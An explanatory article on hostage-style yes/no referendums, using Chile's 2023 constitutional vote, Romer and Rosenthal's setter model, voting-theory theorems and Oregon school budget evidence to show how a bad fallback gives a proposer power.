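# Hostage-style voting: how a yes/no vote forces a choice between two evils, and how approval and ranked ballots change it

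## What is hostage-style voting, and why does it arise even when everyone votes honestly?

Hostage-style voting is an informal name for a yes/no vote in which many voters back an option they dislike because the only other one is worse. Voters can choose only between the proposal and whatever follows its defeat, even if a third option would be more popular. Referendums on constitutions, school budgets and public borrowing often have this form.

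Chile's constitutional referendum of 17 December 2023 put former president Michelle Bachelet in this position. A yes vote would have adopted a new draft constitution, and a no vote would keep the one in force. Bachelet wanted neither. In July 2022 she had backed an earlier draft to replace the same constitution, saying it was not perfect but came close to what she had always dreamed of (EFE news agency, *Bachelet reafirma su apoyo a la nueva Constitución chilena*). Voters rejected that draft in September 2022, with 61.86 percent against (IPP UNAB, *Informe Voz de los votantes*, 2023). Bachelet announced that she would vote against the 2023 draft because it did not unite Chileans. The no side won by 55.76 percent to 44.24 (DecideChile, *Plebiscito Constitucional 2023*, 2024).

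Not every no voter shared her dilemma. According to DecideChile, the no side drew about two million more votes in 2023 than the yes side did in 2022. So at least that many no voters had not supported the earlier draft either, and some of them presumably liked the old constitution well enough.

The proposer is the person or body that decides what goes to the vote, in this case the body that drafted the text. The fallback is what takes effect if the proposal fails, and the status quo is the present state of affairs. In Chile the fallback was the status quo. On the night of the vote, the front page of Puranoticia's *Edición Plebiscito 2023* (2023) reported that the same constitution remained in force after four years of argument. But the fallback can differ from the status quo. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), which set out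 the standard model of such votes, gives two examples of a fallback for a public budget: last year's spending and no spending at all. If the fallback is no spending, a town that rejects the proposed budget could end up far worse off than it is today.

A compromise option is a third option that a majority would prefer to both the proposal and the fallback. It is unclear whether Chile had one. Bachelet said after the vote that the country had lost the chance to agree on a common framework that could represent everyone (Radio Nuevo Mundo, *Bachelet el punto de partida de los acuerdos*, 2023), but no one put such a text to the voters.

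Bachelet kept a fallback she disliked because the only proposal was worse. Other voters face the opposite pressure and accept a proposal they dislike because the fallback is worse. Garrett and McCubbins (2008), in *When Voters Make Laws*, find this pattern in Californian bond measures, in which a public body asks voters for permission to borrow money and raise taxes to repay it. They call it a Hobson's choice between overcrowded schools or hospitals and a new bond. In November 2004, voters in seven communities of San Diego County approved Proposition BB, which allowed up to $496 million of borrowing for hospitals and emergency care. It cost property owners about $17.75 a year for every $100,000 of assessed value, for thirty years. A resident who wanted better emergency rooms under a cheaper plan could not vote for that, and the result does not show how many such residents there were.

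The two situations differ in who holds power. A voter who says yes out of fear of the fallback gives the proposer more than that voter wanted to, whereas a majority that says no stops the proposer, even if it gains nothing new. According to Sur's *Reflexiones sobre el doble rechazo constitucional chileno*, the far right under José Antonio Kast used its majority in the 2023 drafting body to write an ideological text when it might have won over sceptics, and voters rejected the text. Verdugo's *Referéndum y procesos constituyentes* (2023) defends the 2022 referendum because it let voters act as a counterweight to the convention that wrote the first draft, which Verdugo considers the best justification for holding a referendum. This defence is sound but limited, because a veto protects voters from a proposal worse than the fallback but cannot get them anything better than both.

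Researchers seldom use the word "hostage". They usually write about agenda control, forced choice and take-it-or-leave-it offers. They call the proposer the "agenda setter" and the fallback the "reversion" or, in Ali, Bernheim and colleagues' *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (2023), the "default policy". Rosenthal's *The Setter Model* (2012) calls the theory as a whole the "monopoly model" or "setter model". Romer and Rosenthal's older papers can confuse readers because they use "status quo" to mean the fallback. They come close to the hostage image when they write that "the setter exercises a threat over the voters", a threat that grows as the fallback gets worse. Verdugo's subtitle asks whether such a referendum is electoral extortion.

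### One hundred voters and three budgets

In an invented example, a town of 100 voters sets its budget on a scale from 0 to 10. The proposer offers P, at 7.9. If the proposal fails, the budget drops to the fallback F, at 2. A compromise M, at 5, is feasible but not on the ballot. Each voter has a favourite budget and ranks the three options by their distance from it, whether above or below. Voters whose favourite is below 3.5, halfway between F and M, rank F first. Those whose favourite is above 6.45, halfway between M and P, rank P first. Voters in between rank M first, and they prefer F to P if their favourite is below 4.95, halfway between the two, and P to F if it is above.

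| Voters | Favourite budget | Ranking | Vote on P against F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | below 3.5 | F, M, P | no |
| 12 | 3.5 to 4.95 | M, F, P | no |
| 13 | 4.95 to 6.45 | M, P, F | yes |
| 40 | above 6.45 | P, M, F | yes |

P beats F by 53 votes to 47. But M would beat P by 60 to 40, because everyone except the 40 high spenders prefers M to P, and M would beat F by 65 to 35.

Economists call these preferences single-peaked, meaning that each voter has one favorite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. With three options on a line, preferences are single-peaked if nobody ranks the middle one last. Two of the six possible rankings of F, M and P put M last, and no one in the town holds either.

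The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ordered from lowest favourite to highest. In the town of 100, the 50th and 51st voters share that place, and both want 5. An option that beats every other in a one-to-one majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, and here that option is M. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite is always a Condorcet winner, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. The town has an even number of voters, but the result still holds because its two middle voters agree.

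Black's result identifies the option that would win if someone proposed it, but nobody does. The median voter's favourite is usually expected to win because two candidates competing for office each gain by moving towards the median, and they end up there. A proposer with sole control of the ballot has no rival, so Romer and Rosenthal conclude that the median voter cannot simply hold out for a better offer. In the town, the median voter votes yes because P is 2.9 away and F is 3 away.

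The same town can also end up on Bachelet's side of the problem. If the proposal rises from 7.9 to 8.1, the median voter is closer to F, so at least 51 voters say no and the budget falls to 2. This small change replaces an unwanted high budget with an unwanted low one. M would still beat both, but it was not an option in either vote.

Everyone in the town votes sincerely. A sincere vote reports the voter's true preferences, while a strategic vote departs from them to get a better result. The ballot compares only P with F, so the 13 voters who want M but prefer P to F are sincere when they vote yes. If they all voted no in protest, F would win by 60 to 40, and they would get the outcome they like least. The 12 voters who want M and vote no are also sincere, because they prefer F to P. The ballot gives these 25 voters, a quarter of the electorate, no way to express their first choice.

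This separates the yes/no vote from the more familiar lesser-evil problem in elections where each voter marks one candidate. An essay on voting theory, *5 general voting pathologies*, gives an example with 100 voters and three candidates. Sixty voters like B best, but 36 of those fear C and vote for A, while the other 24 fear A and vote for C. A wins by 51 to 49, B gets no votes, and no single voter can improve the result by switching. These voters strategically abandon a compromise that is on the ballot, whereas the town's ballot never included one.

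### Why the count is not to blame

One might suspect majority rule itself. A theorem from 1952 makes that suspicion hard to sustain. Write +1 for a vote for P, −1 for a vote for F and 0 for an abstention. A voting rule turns every list of votes into +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means a tie. The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions:

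- It gives a definite result for every possible list of votes.
- It treats voters equally, so that exchanging ballots between voters changes nothing (anonymity).
- It treats the two options equally, so that if every vote flips, the result flips (neutrality).
- It responds to support: if some voters move towards an option and none move away, the result does not turn against that option, and a tie breaks in its favour (positive responsiveness).

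Hansen (2009), in slides under the same title, lays out the short proof step by step. Anonymity means that only the vote totals matter. Suppose the two options have equal totals. Flipping every vote leaves the totals unchanged, so the result must stay the same, but neutrality requires it to flip. Only a tie meets both requirements. If one vote for P is then added, positive responsiveness breaks the tie for P, and further votes for P cannot undo that. The same argument with the options exchanged covers F, so the rule must be simple majority.

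Positive responsiveness also means that an honest vote is always at least as good as a dishonest one. If a voter who prefers P to F switches from yes to no, P loses a vote and F gains one. However the other 99 people vote, this can worsen P's result or leave it unchanged, but never improve it. Brams and Fishburn (2002), in *Voting Procedures*, note that the argument covers every two-option rule under which extra support never hurts an option, so it holds for special majorities too. In 2006 a hospital bond in San Diego County, Proposition T, won about 65 percent of the vote but failed because Californian law requires two thirds. That rule breaks neutrality by favouring the fallback, but none of the bond's supporters could have helped it by voting no.

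May's conditions cover only the options on the ballot, so neutrality guarantees equal treatment for P and F but doesn't apply to M. A count can be fair in every sense May defined and still produce a budget that 60 voters in 100 would exchange for M. The counting method isn't what puts pressure on the 13 reluctant yes voters. They are under pressure because the ballot doesn't include M.

Honest voting is guaranteed to be a voter's best strategy only when there are two possible final outcomes, and a ballot with two options doesn't always ensure that. Brams and Fishburn illustrate this with three voters and a series of majority votes. Voter 1 ranks the options a, b, c; voter 2 ranks them c, a, b; voter 3 ranks them b, c, a. They first choose between a and b, and the winner then meets c. If all vote honestly, a wins the first vote and then loses to c, voter 1's last choice. If voter 1 instead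 votes for b at the start, b wins that vote and then beats c. Voter 1 gets a better result by voting dishonestly because three final outcomes were possible, even though each vote offered only two options.

A referendum that might lead to another referendum has the same structure. A Chilean who preferred the 2022 draft to the existing constitution could still have had a reason to reject it, in the hope of a better draft later. By November 2023 there was little reason for that hope, because President Gabriel Boric had said that the coming vote would be the last attempt (IPP UNAB, *Resultados sondeo Caminos Constituyentes noviembre*, 2023). Voters also need to know what the outcomes are. *Busy Voters* (Lupia, 1992) showed that when one proposer controls the ballot, any degree of voter uncertainty can, under certain conditions, leave the electorate choosing between the status quo and the proposer's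 favourite policy, neither of which is close to what the median voter wants.

### The price of a third option

Adding M to the ballot is the obvious remedy, but it removes the guarantee that voting honestly is in a voter's best interest. Suppose the town lists all three budgets and each voter marks one. Honest votes give P 40, F 35 and M 25, so P wins again. But the 35 low spenders prefer M to P, and if 16 of them mark M instead of F, M wins with 41 votes to 40. M can now win, but only if some voters hide their first choice.

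A better ballot cannot remove this problem altogether. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in a 1975 paper, independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to any rule that lets voters rank the options in any order, always names exactly one winner without using chance, and has at least three possible winners. Unless one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among those possible winners always wins, there is at least one situation in which a voter can misreport his or her ranking and get a result he or she prefers to the one an honest ballot would give. Gibbard's more general theorem also covers systems in which voters grade the options instead of ranking them, as Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* notes.

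Dropping a condition can remove the incentive to vote dishonestly, but doing so has drawbacks. Majority rule gives voters no reason to be dishonest when there are only two options, but that is the yes/no vote with M left out. Comparing every pair of options by majority would also remove the incentive if voters could submit only single-peaked rankings, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Hervé Moulin (1980). The town's true preferences are single-peaked, but its voters can still submit rankings that are not, and a high spender who wants to defeat the compromise can put M last.

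A yes/no vote gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences, but it does so by excluding M. A ballot with three options lets M compete, but in some situations it rewards a voter for misreporting. How serious this tradeoff is depends on the voting rule. The theorem guarantees that opportunities for strategic voting exist, but it doesn't establish how often they arise or whether voters would notice them. Voters would need to know a good deal about how everyone else will vote, and under some rules it is also very hard to compute which false ballot would help.

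Not every strategic vote is harmful. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argued in 2008 that voters do nothing troubling when they back a compromise they really prefer to the option that would otherwise win. Their example is the Ralph Nader supporter who voted for Al Gore in the 2000 American presidential election to keep out George W. Bush. Low spenders who mark M are doing the same thing. But a high spender who ranks M last to help P is voting against the compromise, and a rule that encourages such votes can defeat the compromise it was meant to make possible.

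## How does a bad fallback let the proposer get more than the majority wants?

The town of 100 voters would approve a budget of 7.9 and reject one of 8.1. The largest budget a majority would approve lies between those two figures and depends on both the fallback and what the voters want. A proposer who knows both can ask for that amount.

Romer and Rosenthal's simplified 1978 model assumes a single vote in which everyone turns out and decides independently, without trading favours. The law fixes the fallback, and everyone knows what it and the proposal would bring. The proposer knows every voter's preferences and wants the largest budget that can pass. Romer and Rosenthal have in mind someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe the service is vital to the community or may just enjoy running a large agency.

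Each voter's preferences over budgets are single-peaked. A voter says yes if the proposal is at least as good for him or her as the fallback, so each voter has a range of acceptable budgets, and the range widens as the fallback gets worse. The proposer then solves a short problem. Write b(i, E) = 1 if voter i says yes to a budget E, and 0 if not. With n voters, she chooses

the largest E for which b(1, E) + … + b(n, E) ≥ n/2.

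The main result is that, as long as the fallback lies below the median voter's favourite budget, lowering it never reduces the budget that passes. Suppose a voter approves 7 when the fallback is 4, and the fallback then drops to 2. Because 4 lies between 2 and 7, a voter with a single peak must prefer 4 to at least one of them. This voter likes 7 at least as much as 4, so they must prefer 4 to 2, and therefore 7 to 2. The proposer keeps every yes vote for 7 and may gain new ones.

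### How much can the proposer ask for?

If voters judge budgets only by their distance from a favourite, the limit has a simple formula. Let t be a voter's favourite and q a fallback below it. A proposal p above t is acceptable if p is no further away than q:

p − t ≤ t − q, which means p ≤ 2t − q.

This limit rises with t, so if the median voter accepts a proposal, everyone with a higher favourite also accepts it, and together they are enough to pass it. If the median voter refuses, everyone with a lower favourite refuses too. The largest budget that can pass is therefore 2m − q, where m is the median voter's favourite (5 in the town).

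| Fallback q | Largest budget that passes | Excess over the median voter's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

Lowering the fallback by one unit lets the proposer pass a budget one unit larger. The largest budget that can pass is exactly as far from the median voter's preferred budget as the fallback is, so that voter is no better off approving it than defeating it, and the proposer gets all of the gain.

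The proposer loses this power when the fallback is above 5. If the fallback is 6, the median voter and everyone with a lower favourite prefer 6 to anything larger, so no increase can pass. A cut to 5 would pass, but the proposer doesn't want to offer one, so the budget stays at 6. The median voter gets a budget of 5 only if the fallback is already 5.

The proposer may not want the largest budget that would pass. If her own favourite is 7 and the fallback is 2, she asks for 7, although 8 would pass. With a fallback of 4, she can get only 6. The formula also assumes that the median voter minds overspending and underspending equally. A median voter who minds overspending twice as much would accept at most 6.5 when the fallback is 2. But a worse fallback still never leads to a smaller budget, as long as voters have single-peaked preferences.

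Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that voters can be better off if the proposer may raise some tax without asking them, a result they admit looks perverse. Suppose the town's school board can levy 4 without a vote. The fallback is then 4, and the board can get 6. If the board needs approval for any tax at all, the fallback is 0 and it can get 10. Everyone whose favourite is below 8 prefers 6 to 10, so requiring approval for the whole tax, which seems to give voters more control, can leave most of them worse off.

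Two candidates competing for votes would both offer 5, whatever the fallback. The theories therefore make different predictions for places with similar voters but different fallbacks. This is why researchers later studied Oregon, where school districts had fallbacks of very different sizes.

### The old bridge and the new one

In the town, the fallback is itself a budget, but Romer and Rosenthal also consider a case where it is not. A highway department wants to replace a bridge, which requires demolishing the old one, and a special charge on residents would pay for the new one. If voters refuse, they keep the old bridge, whose value to them doesn't depend on the price of the new one.

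The example has three voters, each with a single favourite level of spending on the new bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a sum so large that all three voters would prefer a smaller one. If it is good enough, the department gets nothing. In standard cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, the old bridge's value affects whether a new bridge is worth building, but not the best size for it.

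The voter whose consent the department needs also changes as the old bridge improves, and is not always the one with the middle favourite. The formula 2m − q doesn't show this because it assumes symmetric preferences and a fallback on the same line as the proposals.

A separate fallback can also leave majority rule without a winner. In an invented version of the example, the new bridge could be small, medium or large:

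| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | small, old, medium, large |
| 2 | medium, small, large, old |
| 3 | large, old, medium, small |

Among the three new bridges, everyone's preferences are single-peaked, and the medium one beats the other two. But voters 1 and 3 prefer the old bridge to the medium one, voters 1 and 2 prefer the small one to the old one, and voters 2 and 3 prefer the medium one to the small one. These majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. A department that controls the ballot can offer the large bridge against the old one. Voters 2 and 3 vote yes, although voters 1 and 2 prefer the medium bridge to the large one.

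Romer and Rosenthal count this decisiveness as an advantage of agenda control, since open competition between proposals might never produce a decision. The advantage is weak because a coin toss would also produce one.

### Does starting from zero save money?

When Romer and Rosenthal were writing, the United States Congress was considering a bill that would require it to renew federal programmes at least every five years and review each one from a base of zero. Supporters of "zero-base budgeting" wanted to clear out programmes that had outlived their purpose. Most critics worried about the workload, or about leaving national defence without a budget while Congress reviewed it.

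Romer and Rosenthal also object that the reform might make agencies stronger. If a committee's median member wants 5 and the programme would otherwise continue at 4, the agency can get at most 6. If the programme would otherwise fall to zero, the agency can get as much as 10. An agency that wants a larger budget may therefore support a rule that threatens to abolish it.

Romer and Rosenthal offer this as speculation that goes beyond their formal model, and it holds only under two conditions. The agency must keep control over what the committee votes on. If members who want to spend less can amend the request, the agency can no longer make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They think the danger is greatest when reviews or a crisis overwhelm the committees, which then stop looking closely. A majority must also want to keep the programme. If a majority would be glad to see it end, the threat of a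 zero budget gives the agency no leverage, and the reform would work as intended.

### Fallbacks that proposers inherit and fallbacks they choose

A school superintendent who warns of closures may be describing a law that someone else wrote. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law sets the fallback and the proposer cannot change it. Hostage-taking in the strict sense, however, requires the person who makes the demand to control what happens if the others refuse it.

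Control over the fallback is tempting because, under the formula, a proposer who lowers the fallback by one unit can raise the budget by one unit. She risks nothing in the model, because she knows the voters perfectly and her proposal never fails. A real proposer can misjudge the voters, lose the vote, and have to run the schools on the fallback budget she cut.

If a threat depends on the proposer's own choice, it also works only if voters believe she would carry it out. A superintendent who could reopen the schools after a defeat probably would, since she values them more than most people do. Voters who realise this have little reason to approve a larger budget than they want. If the law closes the schools, she cannot reopen them, so voters have no reason to suspect a bluff. A fallback the proposer inherits can therefore put more pressure on voters than one she chooses, even though she is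 less to blame for it.

Some cases fall between the two. An agency that lobbies for zero-base budgeting is trying to change the law in a way that will later strengthen its bargaining position. A proposer who cannot alter the fallback can also exploit voters' ignorance of it. In a 1990 model by the political scientist Jeffrey Banks, voters know the proposal but not the fallback, and they draw conclusions about the fallback from the proposal.

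When the law sets a harsh fallback, legislators can replace it with a milder one, as Oregon's did in 1987. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this change sharply limited the proposer's threat. If the proposer chooses the fallback herself, someone has to take that choice away from her.

### Can voters refuse and wait for a better offer?

A majority that dislikes a budget of 8 might vote it down in the hope of seeing 6 next month. A well-known argument by the economist Ronald Coase suggests this should work. He argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good cannot keep the price high, because buyers expect a cut and wait for it. Evdokimov (2022), in *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining*, asks whether the argument also applies to votes. If it does, voters will compare a proposal with the one they expect next, and the fallback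 will matter much less.

New York school budgets give voters this opportunity. Around 750 districts vote each year, and a district whose budget fails can revise it and hold a second vote. If that fails too, a contingency plan bars any increase over the previous year's spending. According to Evdokimov, from 2015 to 2019 voters rejected between 0.7 and 2.4 percent of first budgets each year, and between 16.7 and 33.3 percent of revised ones. Voters rarely reject a first budget, but we can't tell from these figures whether they are content or whether officials know how far they can go.

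Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended their model to a sequence of votes and to uncertain turnout. Their voters compare each proposal with the fallback and ignore any later proposals. Rosenthal and Zame (2022), in *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters*, let voters anticipate a second proposal, while the proposer is unsure what voters want.

In an invented example, two towns each have a fallback budget of 0. In both, the proposer thinks there is a 45 percent chance that the median voter wants a budget of 5 and would accept up to 10. Otherwise, the median voter wants 3 and would accept up to 6 in the first town, and wants 2 and would accept up to 4 in the second. Voters lose nothing by waiting, and they vote yes when indifferent. The table gives the average budget the proposer can expect.

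| What the median voter may want | One offer | Two offers, voters do not look ahead | Two offers, voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 3 | 6 | 7.8 | 6 |
| 5 or 2 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 4.9 |

When the median voter's favourite could be 5 or 3, a proposer with one offer plays safe and asks for 6. If she has two offers and the voters do not look ahead, she tries 10 first and asks for 6 if it fails. If the voters do look ahead, a median voter who wants 5 turns down 10 because he knows that 6 will follow. Nothing above 6 can then pass, so the second offer does not help the proposer.

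Waiting is less attractive when the median voter's favourite is either 5 or 2. A proposer with a single offer gambles on 10, because she prefers a 45 percent chance of 10 to a certain 4. With two offers, she would follow a refusal with 4. A median voter who wants 5 likes 4 no better than 6, so he accepts 6 at once. The proposer therefore gets 6 if the voter wants 5 and 4 if he wants 2, which is better for her on average than the gamble. The voter who wants 5 also gains, because he gets 6 instead of 10.

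Rosenthal and Zame find both patterns. In their results, a proposer never does worse with two chances than with one, and voters may also gain from the second chance. For some electorates, foresight wipes out the proposer's benefit from that chance, but for others she does even better with far-sighted voters than with naive ones. Foresight can work against voters if, for instance, a more generous electorate may turn out next time. People who fear that it will approve something larger have a reason to accept a first proposal they would otherwise refuse.

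Coase's argument fails in the town with favourites of 5 and 2 because a buyer always wants a lower price, but a voter who wants 5 does not want the budget to keep falling. Evdokimov shows that the proposer keeps some of her power when the possible favourites are far enough apart. Evdokimov also predicts, but does not test, that school budgets are larger in New York than in otherwise similar districts in New Jersey, where a contingency plan takes effect after a single defeat.

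A stricter majority requirement can leave voters worse off. If a budget needs more votes, the proposer's second offer must satisfy a more reluctant voter, so it might be 3 instead of 4. A voter who wants 5 would then accept a first offer of up to 7, rather than 6, to avoid the second. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, finds that this can happen when one voter is much better informed than the rest and voters' favourites differ moderately.

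A proposer can also gain by starting with a low offer and then raising it. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) studies a proposer who can keep making offers indefinitely to someone with a veto, such as a committee's median voter. On the town's scale, suppose the fallback is 0, the proposer wants 10, and the voter wants either 4 or 6. If she starts high and makes concessions, a voter who wants 6 will hold out for 8, the most that a voter who wants 4 would accept. But she can start by offering slightly less than 2. A voter who wants 4 takes it because he expects only 10 afterwards, which he likes less than the fallback. A voter who wants 6 refuses, which reveals what he wants. The proposer can then insist on 10, and he accepts because 10 is closer to 6 than 0 is.

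This "leapfrogging" is worthwhile if the probability that the voter wants 6 is above three quarters. It also depends on what both sides expect. In a more general version of the model, the same voters and proposer can reach an outcome in which she concedes quickly. The authors attribute the difference to norms, so a voter can't tell from the theory alone whether to hold out.

Refusing can help voters in these models only because the proposer is unsure what they want. The political scientist David Primo showed in 2002 that if she knows, and the policy is a single number such as a budget, repeated offers get her the same result as one offer. In the town with a fallback of 2, everyone can see that her last offer will be 8 and will pass, so turning down 8 earlier only postpones it.

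### When more rounds mean more power

With several issues at stake, a proposer who makes successive offers can do far better than 2m − q. Whatever passes becomes the fallback for the next round, and the policy that survives the last round takes effect. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), the working-paper version of their 2023 article on legislatures, shows that the proposer can get her favourite outcome even if voters foresee every step.

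Their example has four policies. The proposer likes w best, then x, y and z, and the fallback at the start is z.

| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | z, w, x, y |
| 2 | x, y, z, w |
| 3 | y, z, w, x |

All three voters prefer z to w. Yet with three rounds the proposer gets w, by proposing y, then x, then w. The reasoning runs backwards from the end:

- In the last round, she offers the policy she likes best among those that can beat the fallback. If the fallback is x, she offers w, and voters 1 and 3 approve it. If it is y, she offers x, and voters 1 and 2 approve it. If it is z, only y can win.
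- In the second round, suppose the fallback is y and she proposes x. Approving x leads to w, and refusing it leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w, so they approve.
- In the first round, approving y leads to w by the same route. Refusing it leaves z in place with two rounds to go, which leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they approve again.

Voter 3 likes y best, but she cannot keep it, because voters 1 and 2 would later replace it with x, the policy she likes least. So she helps pass w. The proposer doesn't need a terrible fallback written into law, because each majority fears the bargain that another majority would strike.

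The result requires what Ali and colleagues call manipulability, which means that for every policy except the proposer's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. This almost always holds when policies differ along three or more dimensions, but usually fails with one or two. It also holds if the proposer can add payments to particular voters, even though she ends up making none. On the town's budget line, a proposer who wants 10 cannot move the budget from 5, because 5 is the median voter's favourite and no majority will vote to leave it. She therefore has a motive to bundle the budget with other matters.

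The proposer also needs enough rounds, including a final one. Three rounds are enough if she can offer payments and a simple majority decides. Comparing their model with others that have no deadline, Ali and colleagues find that the chance to reopen any decision restrains her. Diermeier and Fong (2008), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, attribute this to members without the power to propose, who protect one another's benefits because anyone who loses theirs will be in a weaker position later. A proposer therefore gains from inventing a deadline if none exists.

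The results on repeated offers differ mainly because of what the proposer knows and how many issues are at stake. In Rosenthal and Zame's model, the proposer must guess what voters want, so a voter who refuses an offer can hope she will think he is less willing to spend than he is. In the example with four policies, the proposer knows every voter's ranking, so refusing cannot mislead her. The changing fallback matters less than it might seem, because Ali and colleagues get similar results for procedures that end at the first approval.

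Most referendums on a single budget are closer to Rosenthal and Zame's model. A draft constitution covers enough issues to satisfy the condition about dimensions, but the country would also have to hold several binding votes before a known deadline, and its voters would have to reason backwards through them. That is plausible for a legislature in the last week before a budget is due, but much less plausible for a national electorate.

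### When voters cannot see what they are voting on

So far, voters have known what the proposal contains. In Lupia's *Busy Voters*, they know the fallback but not the details of the proposal or what the proposer wants. The proposer offers her own favourite because voters would not be able to tell if she offered something more moderate, and so could not reward her for it.

In the town, a proposer who wants 10 would offer 10, although informed voters with a fallback of 2 would accept no more than 8. Whether she wins depends on what voters guess the proposal contains. The further the fallback is from the median voter's favourite, the more likely they are to vote for the proposal, whatever is really in it, so a bad fallback can help her pass something even worse than the fallback.

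Voters can use a sponsor's spending as a clue to how much a measure would change. Successful sponsors in California spent an average of $755,000 to qualify for the November 1988 ballot, and nobody pays that much for a trivial change. Voters who would accept only a small change can therefore conclude that they should vote no. In laboratory elections that Lupia ran, the option that a fully informed majority would have chosen won 22 out of 40 times when voters had no clues, 69 out of 80 times when they saw the proposer pay to enter, and 37 out of 40 times when they were fully informed.

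Endorsements can also help voters who don't know the details of a proposal. In a 1988 exit poll on insurance reform in California, Lupia found that people who knew where prominent groups stood, but could not answer questions about the details, voted much like similar people who could answer them.

These clues help voters pick the better of two options and can stop a bad proposal from winning, but they don't make the proposer offer a better one. In the model, as long as voters can't see the proposal itself, her best offer is still her own favourite, even when they know exactly what she wants.

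### Votes that leave the final choice open

Some referendums leave the final policy open. For example, shareholders may vote on a ceiling for executive pay and leave the package to the board, and Italian voters can repeal a law without choosing its replacement. In *Referenda and Partial Commitment in Policy-Making*, Heese (2026) asks which votes of this kind work best when each voter knows a little about whether a policy is a good idea and the policymaker learns from the vote total.

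Binding the policymaker tightly to a vote can stop her from choosing the right policy. Suppose that a high level of spending is right, but the rules allow it only if 85 percent vote yes. If each voter has only a rough idea of the facts, perhaps 60 percent will vote yes. The policymaker can infer from this result that high spending is right, but she is not allowed to choose it. If the vote isn't binding at all, however, people may have no reason to vote informatively.

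Heese finds that the vote that gives the policymaker the best worst-case payoff is one that controls a single option. For example, voters might decide only whether to allow the maximum. Or, in a "gateway" referendum, they might decide whether to leave the status quo, and the policymaker then chooses among the alternatives. In the basic model, the voters and the policymaker have the same payoff, so they would agree on what to do if they all knew the facts. Heese also considers an extension where some groups of voters want different things.

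Romer and Rosenthal's proposer, who always wants more, would use such freedom to spend as much as she could. If voters ruled out only a budget of 10, she would choose one just below it. If they opened the gateway, she would choose 10. Voters who foresaw this in the town with a fallback of 2 would keep the gateway shut, because the median voter wants 5, which is closer to 2 than to 10. The same voters would approve a written proposal of 7.9. A take-it-or-leave-it offer at least binds the proposer to her own text, so both she and the median voter can get a budget they prefer to the fallback.

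## How large was the effect in Oregon's school budget votes?

Oregon's school districts voted on their budgets under rules close to the setter model's. School officials wrote the proposal, a simple majority decided, and the state constitution set the fallback. In 1916 Oregonians approved an amendment that limited a tax levy to the previous year's total plus 6 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure Nos. 320-321, Tax and County Indebtedness Limitations Initiative (1916)*. In later decades the limit worked through a "tax base", the amount a district could levy each year without a vote. The base could grow by 6 percent a year, and a district that passed up an increase lost it for good, according to Linhares (2011) in *Recent History of Oregon's Property Tax System*.

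The fallback therefore depended on past levies, not on what the schools now cost. Some districts had no tax base and had to put a levy on the ballot every year. As late as 1989 this was true of 100 of the state's 303 districts (Mathis (1989), in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*). Portland's fallback, by contrast, was so high that its board usually held no vote. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, report that Oregon districts that held no vote spent, as a group, over 99 percent of what the fallback allowed. This fits the model, in which a proposer who cannot win an increase takes the whole fallback.

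A district that lost a vote could try again with the same fallback. State law allowed six attempts in 1971 and never more than eight. If they all failed and the fallback was too small, the schools closed, in some districts for months. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* counted nine closures between 1976 and September 1987. That is few for a state with about 300 districts, but closures would also be rare if the threat of one usually persuaded voters to pass a budget.

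### A jump at $211

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted in 1971 on budgets for the coming school year. The average first proposal was $957 per pupil. The average fallback was about $487, made up of $258 in local money and $229 in state aid.

Comparing districts with low and high fallbacks directly would mislead, because rich and poor places want different budgets. Ladha and his co-authors therefore estimate how much a district would want to spend from its families' income, the number of pupils per family, and the cost to a typical household of each extra dollar per pupil. They then add the fallback in two parts. Leaving out the error terms, their equation for the first proposal is

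ln E = demand + 0.134 H + 0.186 ln Z.

E is proposed spending per pupil as voters perceive it. H is 1 if the fallback is too small to open the schools and 0 otherwise, so it adds the same amount for every district under threat of closure. Z is the fallback itself if it is large enough to open the schools, and otherwise the minimum amount needed to open them.

No one told the researchers where the threshold lay. They estimated it together with the other numbers, choosing the combination that made the observed proposals and votes most probable. The result was $211 per pupil, with a standard error of $39. (A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray by chance.)

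The coefficient of 0.134 means that proposals were 14.3 percent higher just below the threshold than just above it. Its standard error is 0.047, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 4 to 25 percent. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the range includes both small and large effects. The percentage applies to the budget as voters perceived it, which left out nearly all state aid. For an average district, the difference comes to about $105 per pupil, or 11 percent of total spending.

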